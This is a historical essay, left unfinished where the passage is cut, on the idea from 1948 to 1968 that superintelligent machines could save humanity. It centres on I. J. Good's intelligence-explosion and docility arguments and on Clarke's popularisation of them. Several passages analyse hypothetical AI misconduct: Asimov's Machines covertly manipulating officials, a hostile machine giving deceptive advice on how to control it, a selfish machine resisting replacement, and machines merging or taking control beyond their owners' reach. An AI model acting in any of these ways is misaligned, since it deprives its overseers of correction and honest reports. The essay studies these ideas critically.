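# The idea that superintelligent machines could save humanity, 1965–2000, and its inheritance

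## What the rescue claim says, and its precursors before 1959

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good began a paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." (Some bibliographies date the paper to 1966.) Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. He was claiming that people will not survive unless they build a machine much cleverer than themselves, and that delay is dangerous. This is a much stronger claim than saying that clever machines will be useful.

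The rescue claim is that humanity's survival, or its escape from its gravest problems, depends on building machines more intelligent than people. Between 1965 and 2000 the roboticist Hans Moravec, the engineer Eric Drexler, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, made some version of this claim or came close to it. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did much to make the destruction of humanity a subject of study, kept parts of the idea and altered others. Writers on artificial intelligence often quote a later paragraph of Good's paper but, according to an essay on Gizmodo, almost always leave out its opening sentence. Many readers probably know Good only as an early writer on runaway machines and don't know about the hope he attached to them.

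Most of the vocabulary comes from Good's much-quoted paragraph, which an extract on Bookmate reproduces. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Most writers now say "superintelligence", meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. The newer word is slightly wider, since it does not require a machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much depends on this proviso, the docility condition, which is easy to overlook.

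### Four assumptions

The rescue claim is true only if four other claims are: that humanity faces dangers it cannot manage with human intelligence alone (danger), that the machine could remove those dangers (ability), that it would do so for humanity and not for its own purposes or for a few owners at everyone else's expense (control), and that it would arrive before the disaster does (timing).

Suppose the world's harvests will collapse in thirty years, no government can organise a remedy, and engineers propose to build a machine that will plan all farming. If farmers would have adapted anyway, the machine may still be worth having, but nobody needed it to survive. If the harvests are failing because of a physical limit that no plan can overcome, a better planner does not help. If the machine plans for high yields but ignores who gets to eat, the result is another disaster. And if it takes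 fifty years to build, it will arrive twenty years after the collapse.

Some of these failures are worse than others. If the danger was never there, or the machine is too weak or too late, people have wasted their effort and perhaps neglected other remedies. If they cannot control the machine, they may end up worse off than if they had built nothing. A more capable machine is also harder to control, because one that can overcome obstacles that defeated every government can presumably overcome a government that wants to switch it off.

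### Adviser, heir or partner

How much the rescue claim depends on each assumption varies with the machine's role, and the later writers disagree about that role. Good thought of the machine mainly as an adviser, and perhaps a governor. A page of quotations at Roanoke College includes his remark that such machines could make "useful political and economic suggestions". Advising in this way is close to governing, because a government that ignores advice that always turns out right will soon look foolish. In this role, the claim depends fully on the control assumption, since people would go on living under the machine's guidance.

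Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's heirs, which he called "mind children" because they would descend from us by culture instead of by genes. Parents do not expect to command their grown children, so on this view docility matters much less. Survival also means something different, because in Moravec's scheme human culture could last forever while human beings died out. A reader who cares about the human beings may not want to call that a rescue. Kurzweil saw the machine as a partner that people would merge with, so that the superior minds would be at least partly ours. The worry is then whether the merged being is still us, instead of whether the machine is on our side.

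### Precursors, 1948–1956

Little of this was new in 1965. In the decade or so after the first electronic computers, several writers had asked whether machines might take over problems that people were handling badly. Their reactions ranged from horror to an engineering proposal.

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher, described the frightening prospect of a governing machine in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Weeks earlier, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published *Cybernetics*, the book that founded the science of control and communication in animals and machines. In *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the historian Mathieu Triclot describes Dubarle's article as the first account of the new science. The French group Pièces et main d'œuvre, which is hostile to technocracy, reprints it in full in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle began with devices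 that already existed or seemed close. The predictor that aimed anti-aircraft guns calculated the most probable position of a pilot who knew he was under fire, and a machine that played chess better than the average player looked feasible. Because large groups of people show statistical regularities in markets and in opinion, Dubarle suggested that a state could collect the data, forecast what people would do and choose its best move. He compared government to the kind of game that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, but with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player. It could leave everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without using any violence from outside the game.

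He wrote that one could dream of a "machine à gouverner", a governing machine, which would make up for the plain inadequacy of politicians and their institutions, "for good or ill, who knows". So Dubarle granted something like the danger assumption, though he had bad government in mind and not extinction. On ability he hesitated. The rules of human games shift as the players react to each result, and he pointed to the Gallup polls, which had just got President Truman's election wrong. As far as he could judge, forecasts would become stable only if the masses were unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, or willing to put themselves in the hands of a few leaders. He did not expect the machine very soon, and added that this was perhaps fortunate. What he feared was success: a world state in which deliberate injustice was the price of the "statistical happiness" of the masses. Control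 in his article is a question about the owners, since a governing machine that worked perfectly for the state would be the nightmare. (Wiener himself, as Triclot, in *Has the cyber-world become a reality?*, reports, held governing machines to be an illusion.)

Isaac Asimov imagined a benevolent version of the same machine in "The Evitable Conflict", a short story that appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and became the last story of the collection *I, Robot*. In 2052, supercomputers known as the Machines run the world economy. They have ended famine, waste and unemployment, according to Deseret News (2026), and Asimov Reviews says people gave them the job because the economy had proved so difficult to manage. When small things start to go wrong, the head of the world government, Stephen Byerley, consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robots. Every robot in Asimov's fiction obeys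 Three Laws, and the First Law forbids it to harm a person or to let a person come to harm. Calvin reasons that the Machines work for the whole species, so for them the law becomes "No Machine may harm humanity", as quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*. The Machines are causing the disturbances themselves, to push members of a group called the Society for Humanity out of powerful positions.

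Byerley is stunned that people may have lost their say in their own future. Calvin replies, in LitCharts' summary, that they never had one, because they were always ruled by social and economic forces they did not understand. The Machines do understand those forces, and perhaps, she says, all conflicts "are finally evitable". Asimov thus assumed danger (people left to themselves fight wars and mismanage economies) and ability, and as a novelist he could choose the timing. On control, his Machines serve people's interests, but nobody can overrule them. Good's docility condition instead requires a machine that helps people keep it in check, and a reader who finds Calvin's answer chilling is noticing this difference. The Machines are also benevolent only because Asimov wrote the Three Laws into them, so anyone making the rescue claim about the real world has to say where such laws would come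 from.

Turing, Good's wartime colleague, did not suggest that intelligent machines would save humanity. In his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, he said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, the species would feel greatly humbled. He put the danger within the next thousand years and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". The talk also gives a reason to doubt that giving orders amounts to control. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he said people can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

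Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk on the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

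It is debatable how seriously Turing meant this. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the talks as utopian satire on intellectuals who cling to their power. He argues that Turing hoped learning machines, taught by individuals instead of corporations or states, would help to spread power more widely. This reading fits the passage in which Turing teases intellectuals who fear for their jobs. Gonçalves still thinks Turing believed the machines were a real possibility. On either reading, Turing assumed the machines would be capable and expected people to lose control. He named no outside danger for the machines to remove, and the only approaching event in his talks is the arrival of the machines themselves.

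The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby did name a danger. "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding", he wrote in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), and it was "getting out of hand". Solving its social and economic problems was a matter of some urgency. Looking for a new Napoleon or Archimedes would not help, because intelligence tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. Ashby compared the search for a genius to a Roman engineer's search for a stronger slave. The real advance came when James Watt tapped the powers of nature, and a modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his command while his muscles supply about a tenth of one. That is a ratio of ten thousand to one, and the same ratio applied to an ordinary IQ of 100 gives Ashby's promise of an IQ of a million. (The number is rhetoric. An IQ ranks a person against a population and means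 nothing at a million.)

Ashby then had to explain how a machine could outdo its designer. He argued that any random source will produce every answer if it runs long enough, so intelligence consists in selecting the right one. He calculated, for example, that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second. A person can make a small selection that sets off a much larger one. Someone who needs a plumber and knows of two makes a one-bit selection by choosing between them. His secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding that plumber's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

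In the social case, the small selection is the choice of goal. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family on less than £500 a year. Engineers would couple the economy to a device that keeps making random changes and can come to rest only when those conditions hold. If the whole system ever settles, it therefore settles in a state that meets them. Ashby's Homeostat was a small working version, made of four connected boxes that tried settings from a random stock of about 300,000 until four needles came to rest at the centre.

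The rest of Ashby's argument addresses the obvious objection that such a search might take for ever. Searching in a model instead of the real economy saves some time, but splitting the problem up saves much more. With a thousand quantities to set, and a hundred possible values for each, no computer could ever try all the combinations. If each quantity can be settled separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which at one a second takes little more than a day. Ashby believed that real economies can be split up in this way to some extent, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately, so his paper proves the ability assumption only in principle.

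Ashby wrote that the building of such machines "can start today", though a working amplifier was still a long way off. People choose the goal and the machine only searches for the means, which seems to leave people in control. But the device would stop at any society that met Ashby's conditions, and a regime of forced labour with a policeman on every corner could meet them all.

Three years later, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good described a machine that designs a better machine, and left open whether the result would be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race".

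## I. J. Good's case for the ultraintelligent machine, 1959–1965

Good came to the subject as a statistician. He was born Isidore Jacob Gudak, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, and at nine or ten he discovered how to find any number up to 1,000 in ten questions, which is possible because each answer can halve the remaining candidates. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, he and Turing had to combine many pieces of weak evidence about how the Germans had set their Enigma cipher machines. Good later championed Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. James Barrat reports in his Gizmodo essay that Good disbelieved in God but kept a small positive probability for God's existence, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly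 zero. Good's forecasts about machines usually come with odds or an error margin too, so it is notable when he leaves them out.

### Utopia or extermination, 1959

Good wrote *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* as a research report for IBM, dated June 1959. Perceptrons, then new, were simple networks of artificial neurons that could learn to sort patterns. In a few lines, he argues that a good enough machine will design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then "clearly" occur. He predicts that machines will take over every problem in science and technology and that nobody will need to work any more.

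Luke Muehlhauser, who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Good's timetable from the same report (Muehlhauser, 2016). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and estimated that, if so, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of 1972 to 1989. Good supposed that the machine that sets off the intelligence explosion might cost $100 million.

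Good then says that the choice between Utopia and extermination will depend on how "the problem is handled by the machines". People can influence this beforehand by giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which Good calls the important thing. If machines do all the science, as he expects, nobody will be well placed to check their work, so the aims they start with will matter enormously. But he doesn't explain how to give a machine an aim, or what would count as serving people. For example, the owner of a machine that kept everyone fed, idle and sedated might well say it was serving them.

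Good expected the explosion to bring leisure, and the only threat to the species he mentioned in the passage was the machines themselves, so he was not yet claiming that they could save humanity. Six years later he wrote that the species would not survive without them.

### The deus ex machina, 1962

Good next took up the subject in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a four-page essay in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of half-formed scientific ideas that he edited. The essay is partly a joke, so it isn't always clear which sentences he would have defended. He began with a saying he had heard too often at conferences, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the saying was becoming less convincing, since programs already played draughts and proved elementary theorems, and some of the proofs were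 better than any the programmers would have thought of. One program had to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. It compared the triangle with its mirror image. The two match side for side, so they are congruent and the angles must be equal.

Good doubted that clever programming would be enough. He thought people would be able to instruct a computer in ordinary typed language if and only if near-perfect machine translation became possible, which would require a deep analysis of meaning. The builders might have to copy something of the brain's structure, using networks of parts that look random and all work at the same time. They would then train the machine like a baby, first by demonstration, with rewards and penalties, and later by talking to it.

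Good then argued that most of the work lies in reaching the lowest levels of intelligence. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and he reckoned that our species accounted for only the last million. He therefore thought the main problem was to build a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard, meaning what the lizard's brain could do if it were larger and educated. A machine at a baby's level would cost many times more, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine".

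Good's lizard is "totally unable to play draughts", though computers in 1962 could play it, so he did not regard success at games as progress up this ladder. He was right to be wary, because skill at one game is weak evidence of general ability. His appeal to evolution is weaker. It uses the time evolution took over a step to measure how hard that step is for engineers, but the two need not correspond. Evolution was not directed at producing people, and for most of those billions of years it may have made no progress in that direction.

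In a note, Good considered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise and "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large. That would explain why genius is close to madness, and why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations. Geniuses and madmen often had bad childhoods. The neuron may already be about as small as it can be without too much noise in its signals, and a much larger head would make a person top-heavy. If he was right, human intelligence is limited partly by the size of head a body can support, which would not limit a machine. However, he had no evidence that large artificial minds would stay well organised, and he cited a colleague's warning that experiments on small networks could mislead people about big ones.

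Good predicted that once machines could design their successors, science would "unquestionably" develop explosively, far faster than ever before. Medicine would make major advances every month, and human scientists might have to take a secondary role.

Good's essay comes closest to describing a rescue when it turns to politics. The machines would have to give political and economic advice, he wrote, to make up for "the problems created by their own existence". He had in mind overpopulation, which would follow from curing disease, and unemployment, which would follow from the cheap robots that the main machines designed. This is a strange reason to want such a machine, because the machine would cause both problems. Unemployment may not need an ultraintelligent remedy either. In the next item in the anthology, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed treating unemployment as a hard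 job and paying people so well for it that they would gladly take half as much in order to work.

Good wrote that if the machines' suggestions were sensible, and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", humanity would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*. (The phrase means "god from the machine". In Greek drama, a crane lowered an actor playing a god onto the stage to resolve a plot that the characters could not.) Good was joking about the boxes, but he saw that sensible advice has no effect unless people take it. He also saw that people give weight to things that look important, though an impressive box would lend the same weight to bad advice.

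Good gave two answers to how such a machine could be motivated if it felt neither pleasure nor pain. He noted that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and he suggested that machines could perhaps feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile is a clear example of an artificial goal, but an uncomfortable one here, because it pursues its target whether or not the people there deserve to be hit.

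Good also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one that would replace it. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would allow the intelligence explosion to continue, but it would leave the machine as selfish as before and much more powerful. Good treated this conflict between the machine's interests and its makers' as an obstacle to progress, where a more cautious engineer would have seen a reason to stop.

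#### One oracle for the world

Good thought machines could share their thoughts far faster than the members of a committee, who have to talk, and he expected the machines to work out for themselves how to do it. If they were linked closely enough, he said, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He thought there should "sooner or later" be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

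Fourteen years after Dubarle had dreaded a world state run with the help of a governing machine, Good half-seriously recommended one. His two proposals do not fit together well. If the United Nations controls the machine, people decide what it connects to, but if the American and Russian machines can merge because they think it best, neither government controls its own machine, and it is hard to see why the United Nations would do better with the combined one. Nor did Good explain why two machines with opposite instructions would agree on anything. They might if both aimed to serve humanity in general, but a Cold War government would hardly have given its machine that aim.

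"For what it is worth", Good's guess for all this was 1978. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, plus or minus 1.0 in the exponent, as Muehlhauser transcribes it. That is a central figure of about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion, and Good thought it cheap at the price. He based it on the cerebral cortex, which he credited with some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred of the branches called dendrites. He added that he might have set the cost too high, because electronic parts would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. (A part that fast could stand in for many neurons, one after another.)

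The essay also contains a second plan, in case machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion in science and the arts would lie with "specially bred men and women". Good thought there was probably no such ceiling, but that if there was one, the bred geniuses might break through it. So in 1962 he did not see the machine as the only route to superior intelligence. That makes it harder to defend his claim, made soon afterwards, that survival depends on the machine.

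### The first ultraintelligent machine, 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks that Good gave at a Los Angeles conference on communication in living things in October 1962 and to a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. By the time the paper came out, he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory. A US National Security Agency bibliography, reprinted in Ptak (2011), lists a May 1963 text by Good with a longer title, which describes a "Subassembly Theory of Memory and Meaning" as an aid to building such a machine economically.

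The duller title describes the published paper fairly. Good gave about four pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and some forty to communication, recall, groups of neurons and the nature of meaning. The paper is less of a manifesto than its famous paragraph alone might suggest. The sentence about survival introduces a theory of how brains store things, because Good argued that people must build the machine to survive, and that to design it they "need to understand more about the human brain or human thought or both". He wanted to take some of the magic out of the subject.

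#### How the explosion is supposed to work

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine implies that it would design machines better than any person could. He concluded that it could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good skipped a step. The machine has to design something better than itself, and being a better designer than people does not obviously guarantee that. The missing step is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it is the best machine they can design, and it designs better than they do, then it can design one better than itself. This nearly works, but Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while hundreds of people would have worked on it over many years. A machine that far surpasses each of them might still fall short of all of them together. Good could reply that such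 a machine would soon make up the difference, especially if its owners can build several. I think that reply is strong, but it adds the assumption that machines can pool their work as well as people do, which Good had argued for in 1962 and did not repeat in the definition.

Even a machine that can improve on itself need not set off an explosion. Suppose the first machine is 100 points better than the best human designer, on some scale, and each new machine adds half as much as the one before: 50 points, then 25, then 12.5. The series never gets beyond 200. If each machine adds as much as the last, or more, there is no limit. The pace is a separate matter. If the first redesign takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, an endless series of redesigns fits into four years, but if every redesign takes ten years, nobody will call it an explosion. Good's paragraph gives no rates.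 This is where the odds and error margins disappear: the explosion is "clearly" coming in 1959, and it comes "unquestionably" in both 1962 and 1965. He hedged about whether people would ever build the machine and hardly at all about what would follow if they did. (A series that stops at 200 might still be enough to save humanity, so the rescue claim can survive without a full explosion.)

#### The reply to Bowden

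In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, who ran the Manchester College of Science and Technology, remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build one, doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent machine.

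Bowden had judged the project by an intermediate stage, whereas Good's reply considers what further spending would buy. Suppose, using the 1962 figure, that $500 million buys a machine that does the work of one competent person. That is absurdly expensive. But on Good's guess, $1 billion would buy a machine that designs its own successors, which would make the second $500 million the best investment in history.

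The argument depends on the doubling, however, which seems to rest on the same intuition as the claim that a baby Newton would take little more to build than a baby. Newton's brain was presumably built much like everyone else's, which is decent evidence that small differences in a brain can produce the range of ability between ordinary people and Newton. But an ultraintelligent machine has to go well beyond Newton, and also beyond the best poet and the best diplomat, and there has never been a brain like that from which to judge how much more it would take. Good could have given a safer answer, since he thought computers had a large advantage in speed. A machine of quite ordinary ability that ran a thousand times as fast as a person would do a thousand years' work in a year, which no human could do.

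#### Keeping it under control

At the end of the famous paragraph, Good set the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

The condition requires that the machine know how people could control it, be willing to tell them, and tell them the truth, and that people be able to follow its advice. At first sight this is circular. A machine that honestly explains how to restrain it is already on its makers' side, and a hostile one could give instructions that look just as good, so people who cannot tell the two apart learn nothing by asking.

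The word "keep" suggests a better reading. Good may have supposed that people begin in control, because they designed the first machine and gave it its aims, and that the difficulty lies in staying in control as it and its successors improve. The argument then works like a mathematical induction. The makers have to get the first machine right without help, but each trustworthy machine then helps them make sure that the next is trustworthy, and advises them on this better than any person could. The plan is reasonable, but it could fail in two ways. If the first machine is subtly wrong, every later one may inherit the fault. And if a machine can be much better at designing a successor than at predicting the successor's aims, the plan can fail at any step.

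Good's favoured design makes the first step harder. He believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he claimed only that his "subassembly" theory would partly explain its behaviour. The theory modified the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had suggested that neurons which repeatedly fire together form "cell assemblies", and that the brain thinks with these. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, Good wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

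In a 1959 paper, which he recalled in a note to his 1962 essay, Good observed that people tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. Training by reward and penalty, which he considered the most likely route to ultraintelligence, is liable to produce such judgements. Good did not connect these remarks, but together they imply that the makers of an ultraintelligent machine, who must decide whether it is docile, would probably be unable to follow its reasoning fully.

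Good's view of the hardware also changed. In 1962 he thought, given the speed of electronics, that he had set the price too high. In 1965 he still expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but he concluded from a quantitative argument that speed alone would not make up for having far fewer connections than a brain. An ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", as organism.earth quotes him, with enormous numbers of parts working at once.

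Good no longer named a year. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century, and wrote that it would change society in an unimaginable way. His one guess about its character was that "probably Man will construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image." This is not entirely reassuring, since Good hoped the machine would rescue humanity. It also reverses the Book of Genesis, in which God makes man in his own image.

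### The argument behind the opening sentence

Good stated his conclusion first and then went straight to the design of the machine, without giving the argument for that conclusion. The missing argument has to include all four assumptions, about danger, ability, control and timing.

The opening sentence is mainly about danger. If survival "depends on" the machine, people will die out without it, but they could still die out with it. Good had written in 1959 that the machines might exterminate everyone. Together, his two claims imply that doing nothing and building the wrong machine are both fatal, and that humanity can survive only by building a docile one.

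Barrat, in the essay on Gizmodo, infers that the dangers Good had in mind were the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. This is plausible, because Good gave the first of his talks in the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and few people in 1965 would have needed to ask why he was worried about survival. But the dangers Good names in the 1962 essay are overpopulation, unemployment and conflict between rival machines, and in his account the machines cause all of them. He mentions disease as a pressing problem, though it had never come close to ending the species. America and Russia appear only as the likely builders of the first two machines.

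It matters which dangers Good had in mind, because a machine that excelled at science would help with some and not others. Pollution is partly a technical problem, and cheap clean energy would do a lot to reduce it. But by 1965 the governments concerned already knew how to avoid a nuclear war, and they lacked a reason to trust each other. A more intelligent machine might find a treaty that nobody had thought of, but it might equally design better missiles for whichever side owned it. Good's only answer is the summit at which the machines merge, which works by taking the decision away from the governments.

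In a bracketed paragraph at the end of the 1962 essay, an editor also questioned how much such machines could do. The editor suggested that some problems might take even a first-rate artificial intelligence a very long time to solve, and that human scientists might have the advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, was a poor one, but the general point is sound, because a machine far cleverer than people would not necessarily solve every problem quickly. Good's case depended on the problems that threaten survival being among those it could solve.

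Good proposed a different safeguard each time he wrote. In 1959 it was an aim to serve people, in 1962 ownership by the United Nations, and in 1965 docility. United Nations ownership would stop one country from using the machine against another, but it would be useless if the machine ignored its owners. An aim to serve people would protect them even if they lost the power to give orders, provided they had specified it correctly. Docility would let them correct a mistake, provided they noticed it. A careful builder would want all three safeguards, but Good never combined them. Vinge later objected in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a machine would not be a tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

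A Bayesian would compare the risk of building the machine with the risk of going without it. Even if Good's estimate of the machine was exactly right, the choice depends on the danger humanity faces without it, which he left unexplained. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a docile machine always saves humanity, an undocile one always destroys it, and the chance of getting a docile one is 50 per cent. People should then build the machine if their chance of surviving without it is only 20 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

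Good's call for "early" construction needs separate support, because he assumed that delay was the greater danger without comparing it with the danger of building too soon. Suppose that ten more years of research would raise the chance that the machine is docile from 50 to 70 per cent. If other dangers carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, people have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the decade, so waiting gives them a 63 per cent chance overall, which is better than building at once. If the yearly risk is 5 per cent, their chance of surviving the decade falls to 60 per cent and waiting gives them 42 per cent overall, so building at once is better.

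Good's dates were not unusual for the time. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", as Muehlhauser records. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected systems with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. By 1970 Good had moved his own estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. By 2000 no such machine had been built, and humanity had survived. This counts against his forecast, but it counts against his paper's opening sentence only if "early" meant "by 2000", and Good never said how long people had.

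## Popular science and fiction take up the claim, 1966–1979

Arthur C. Clarke, a British author of science fiction and popular science, brought Good's claim to a mass readership in December 1968, when *Playboy* published his essay *The Mind of the Machine*. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which he wrote with Stanley Kubrick, had come out that spring. Much of the essay is about what people would do all day once the machines had arrived, a question Good had barely touched.

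### Clarke's version of Good's argument

Clarke had to persuade his readers that machines could think. He wrote that if the brain was a machine, everyone already owned a thinking machine. Even if it was not, a different kind of machine might match it, just as aeroplanes outfly birds despite being made of quite different materials.

Clarke acknowledged that computers could do little in 1968. A program called Doctor, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, had conducted psychiatric interviews so successfully that 60 per cent of the patients refused to believe no human psychiatrist was at the other end. Clarke concluded only that most conversation takes little intelligence. He thought nobody was close to building a machine that could pass for a person on every subject, as Turing's test of machine thinking requires. Oliver Selfridge had remarked that only a "rabid fringe" held that computers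 were already thinking, but Clarke wrote that the fringe would be right in the long run.

Clarke then suggested that each generation of computers in Good's intelligence explosion might last only a few months. He did not say where he got this figure. It matters because people would have almost no time to correct a mistake in one generation before the next arrived.

Clarke reported Good as believing that the survival of "our civilization" may depend on building such machines. Good had written that the survival of man "depends" on their "early" construction. Clarke's changes each make the claim easier to accept, because people have survived the collapse of earlier civilisations, "may" makes the claim less certain, and omitting "early" removes the deadline.

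Clarke also gave the reason that Good's opening sentence lacks. If the machines are more intelligent than people, he wrote, "they can answer all our questions and solve all our problems". This doesn't follow, since even a chess grandmaster can't rescue a hopeless position left by a beginner. Clarke also did not say which problems he meant.

The largest change is that Clarke left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He quoted Good's line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention man need make, and ended the sentence there, so a reader of *Playboy* would not have known that Good had attached any condition. The scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* quotes the condition in full.

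Clarke left out Good's safeguard, but he knew about the danger. He quoted another remark of Good's, that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, but that fire had once helped people to keep "the other animals" at bay. When the machine arrives, Clarke answered, "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them." He also quoted Marvin Minsky on whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke called ominous. He seems to have expected people to lose control of the machines and to get by anyway.

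### Full unemployment and the purpose of life

Clarke thought the fear of automation was justified but premature. So far, he wrote, automation had created more work than it had destroyed, and that might continue for some decades. But long before the late twenty-first century, average and even superior people would find their talents as hard to sell as muscle power. The last jobs to go would be those of gardeners, handymen and fishermen, which involve little data processing but require dexterity and alertness because no two tasks are the same. (Clarke expected trained apes to take many of these jobs.) Society would then have to organise itself around "full unemployment".

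Clarke left the economics to others, but mentioned two schemes. The first, which he did not take very seriously, came from Frederik Pohl's story *The Midas Plague*, in which people get into trouble if they fail to use up their quota of what the automatic factories produce. The second was a basic income. Clarke supposed that a later generation would assume everyone had a right to one from birth, and would find the recent quarrel over Medicare, America's public health insurance for the old, incomprehensible. He also borrowed an argument from the science writer Nigel Calder, who held that work was invented at the start of farming and that people could "disinvent" it, since hunters had lived without it for a hundred times as long.

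Clarke thought that once work was gone, boredom would replace war and hunger as humanity's greatest enemy. He dismissed war, the strongest reason for wanting a rescue, in half a sentence, and gave only a partial reason: machines would have made "getting and spending" obsolete. That might end hunger, but wars have causes other than want, and in 1968 the conflict between the two governments best able to destroy the world was not over food.

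Nearly everyone who ever lived had known only need, he wrote, and had never had the luxury of choice. He suggested that the machine's greatest virtue might be to force people to think about "the purpose and meaning of human existence", much as thermonuclear weapons had forced them to face the realities of war. This benefit is different from survival, and rich people who do not have to work could presumably have been asking the question for centuries.

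Clarke thought humanity's survival depended on what people did. They had about fifty years, he wrote, to bring the whole human race up to the "semiliteracy of the average college graduate". Only then would it have "a sporting chance of seeing the year 2200", because, he argued, truly educated people are never bored. Good thought humanity would die out without the machine, whereas Clarke thought it might die out after the machine came unless people prepared.

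Clarke asked what the best human population would be in a world run by machines, and noted that zero is one possible answer. His own figure was about a million, based on the astronomer Fred Hoyle's idea that the world need not hold many more people than one person could get to know. If the machines decided that more than a million people amounted to an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped "that such drastic measures will not be necessary". Clarke seems to have calculated the cutoff. On the usual scale about one person in 2,300 scores above 150, which would leave some 1.3 million of the three billion people he counted. He was joking, but he relied on the hope that the machines would not need to go so far, whereas Good had relied on the machine being docile.

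The survivors would live as nomads in a world that had mostly gone back to wilderness, while the machines pursued their own purposes in the deep sea or in orbit. The two societies would have little contact and never come into conflict. Clarke argued that this could be stable for many centuries by pointing to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who reject much of modern technology and flourish inside a society that uses it. The comparison shows that a weaker group can live well beside a stronger one that it does not understand or control. But the Amish are protected by American law, and their neighbours are human beings who mostly share their idea of what it is wrong to do to people. The "other animals" in Clarke's essay also lived beside a cleverer species, without such protection, and he gave no reason why the machines would have a law or conscience of that sort.

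### Machines as rulers

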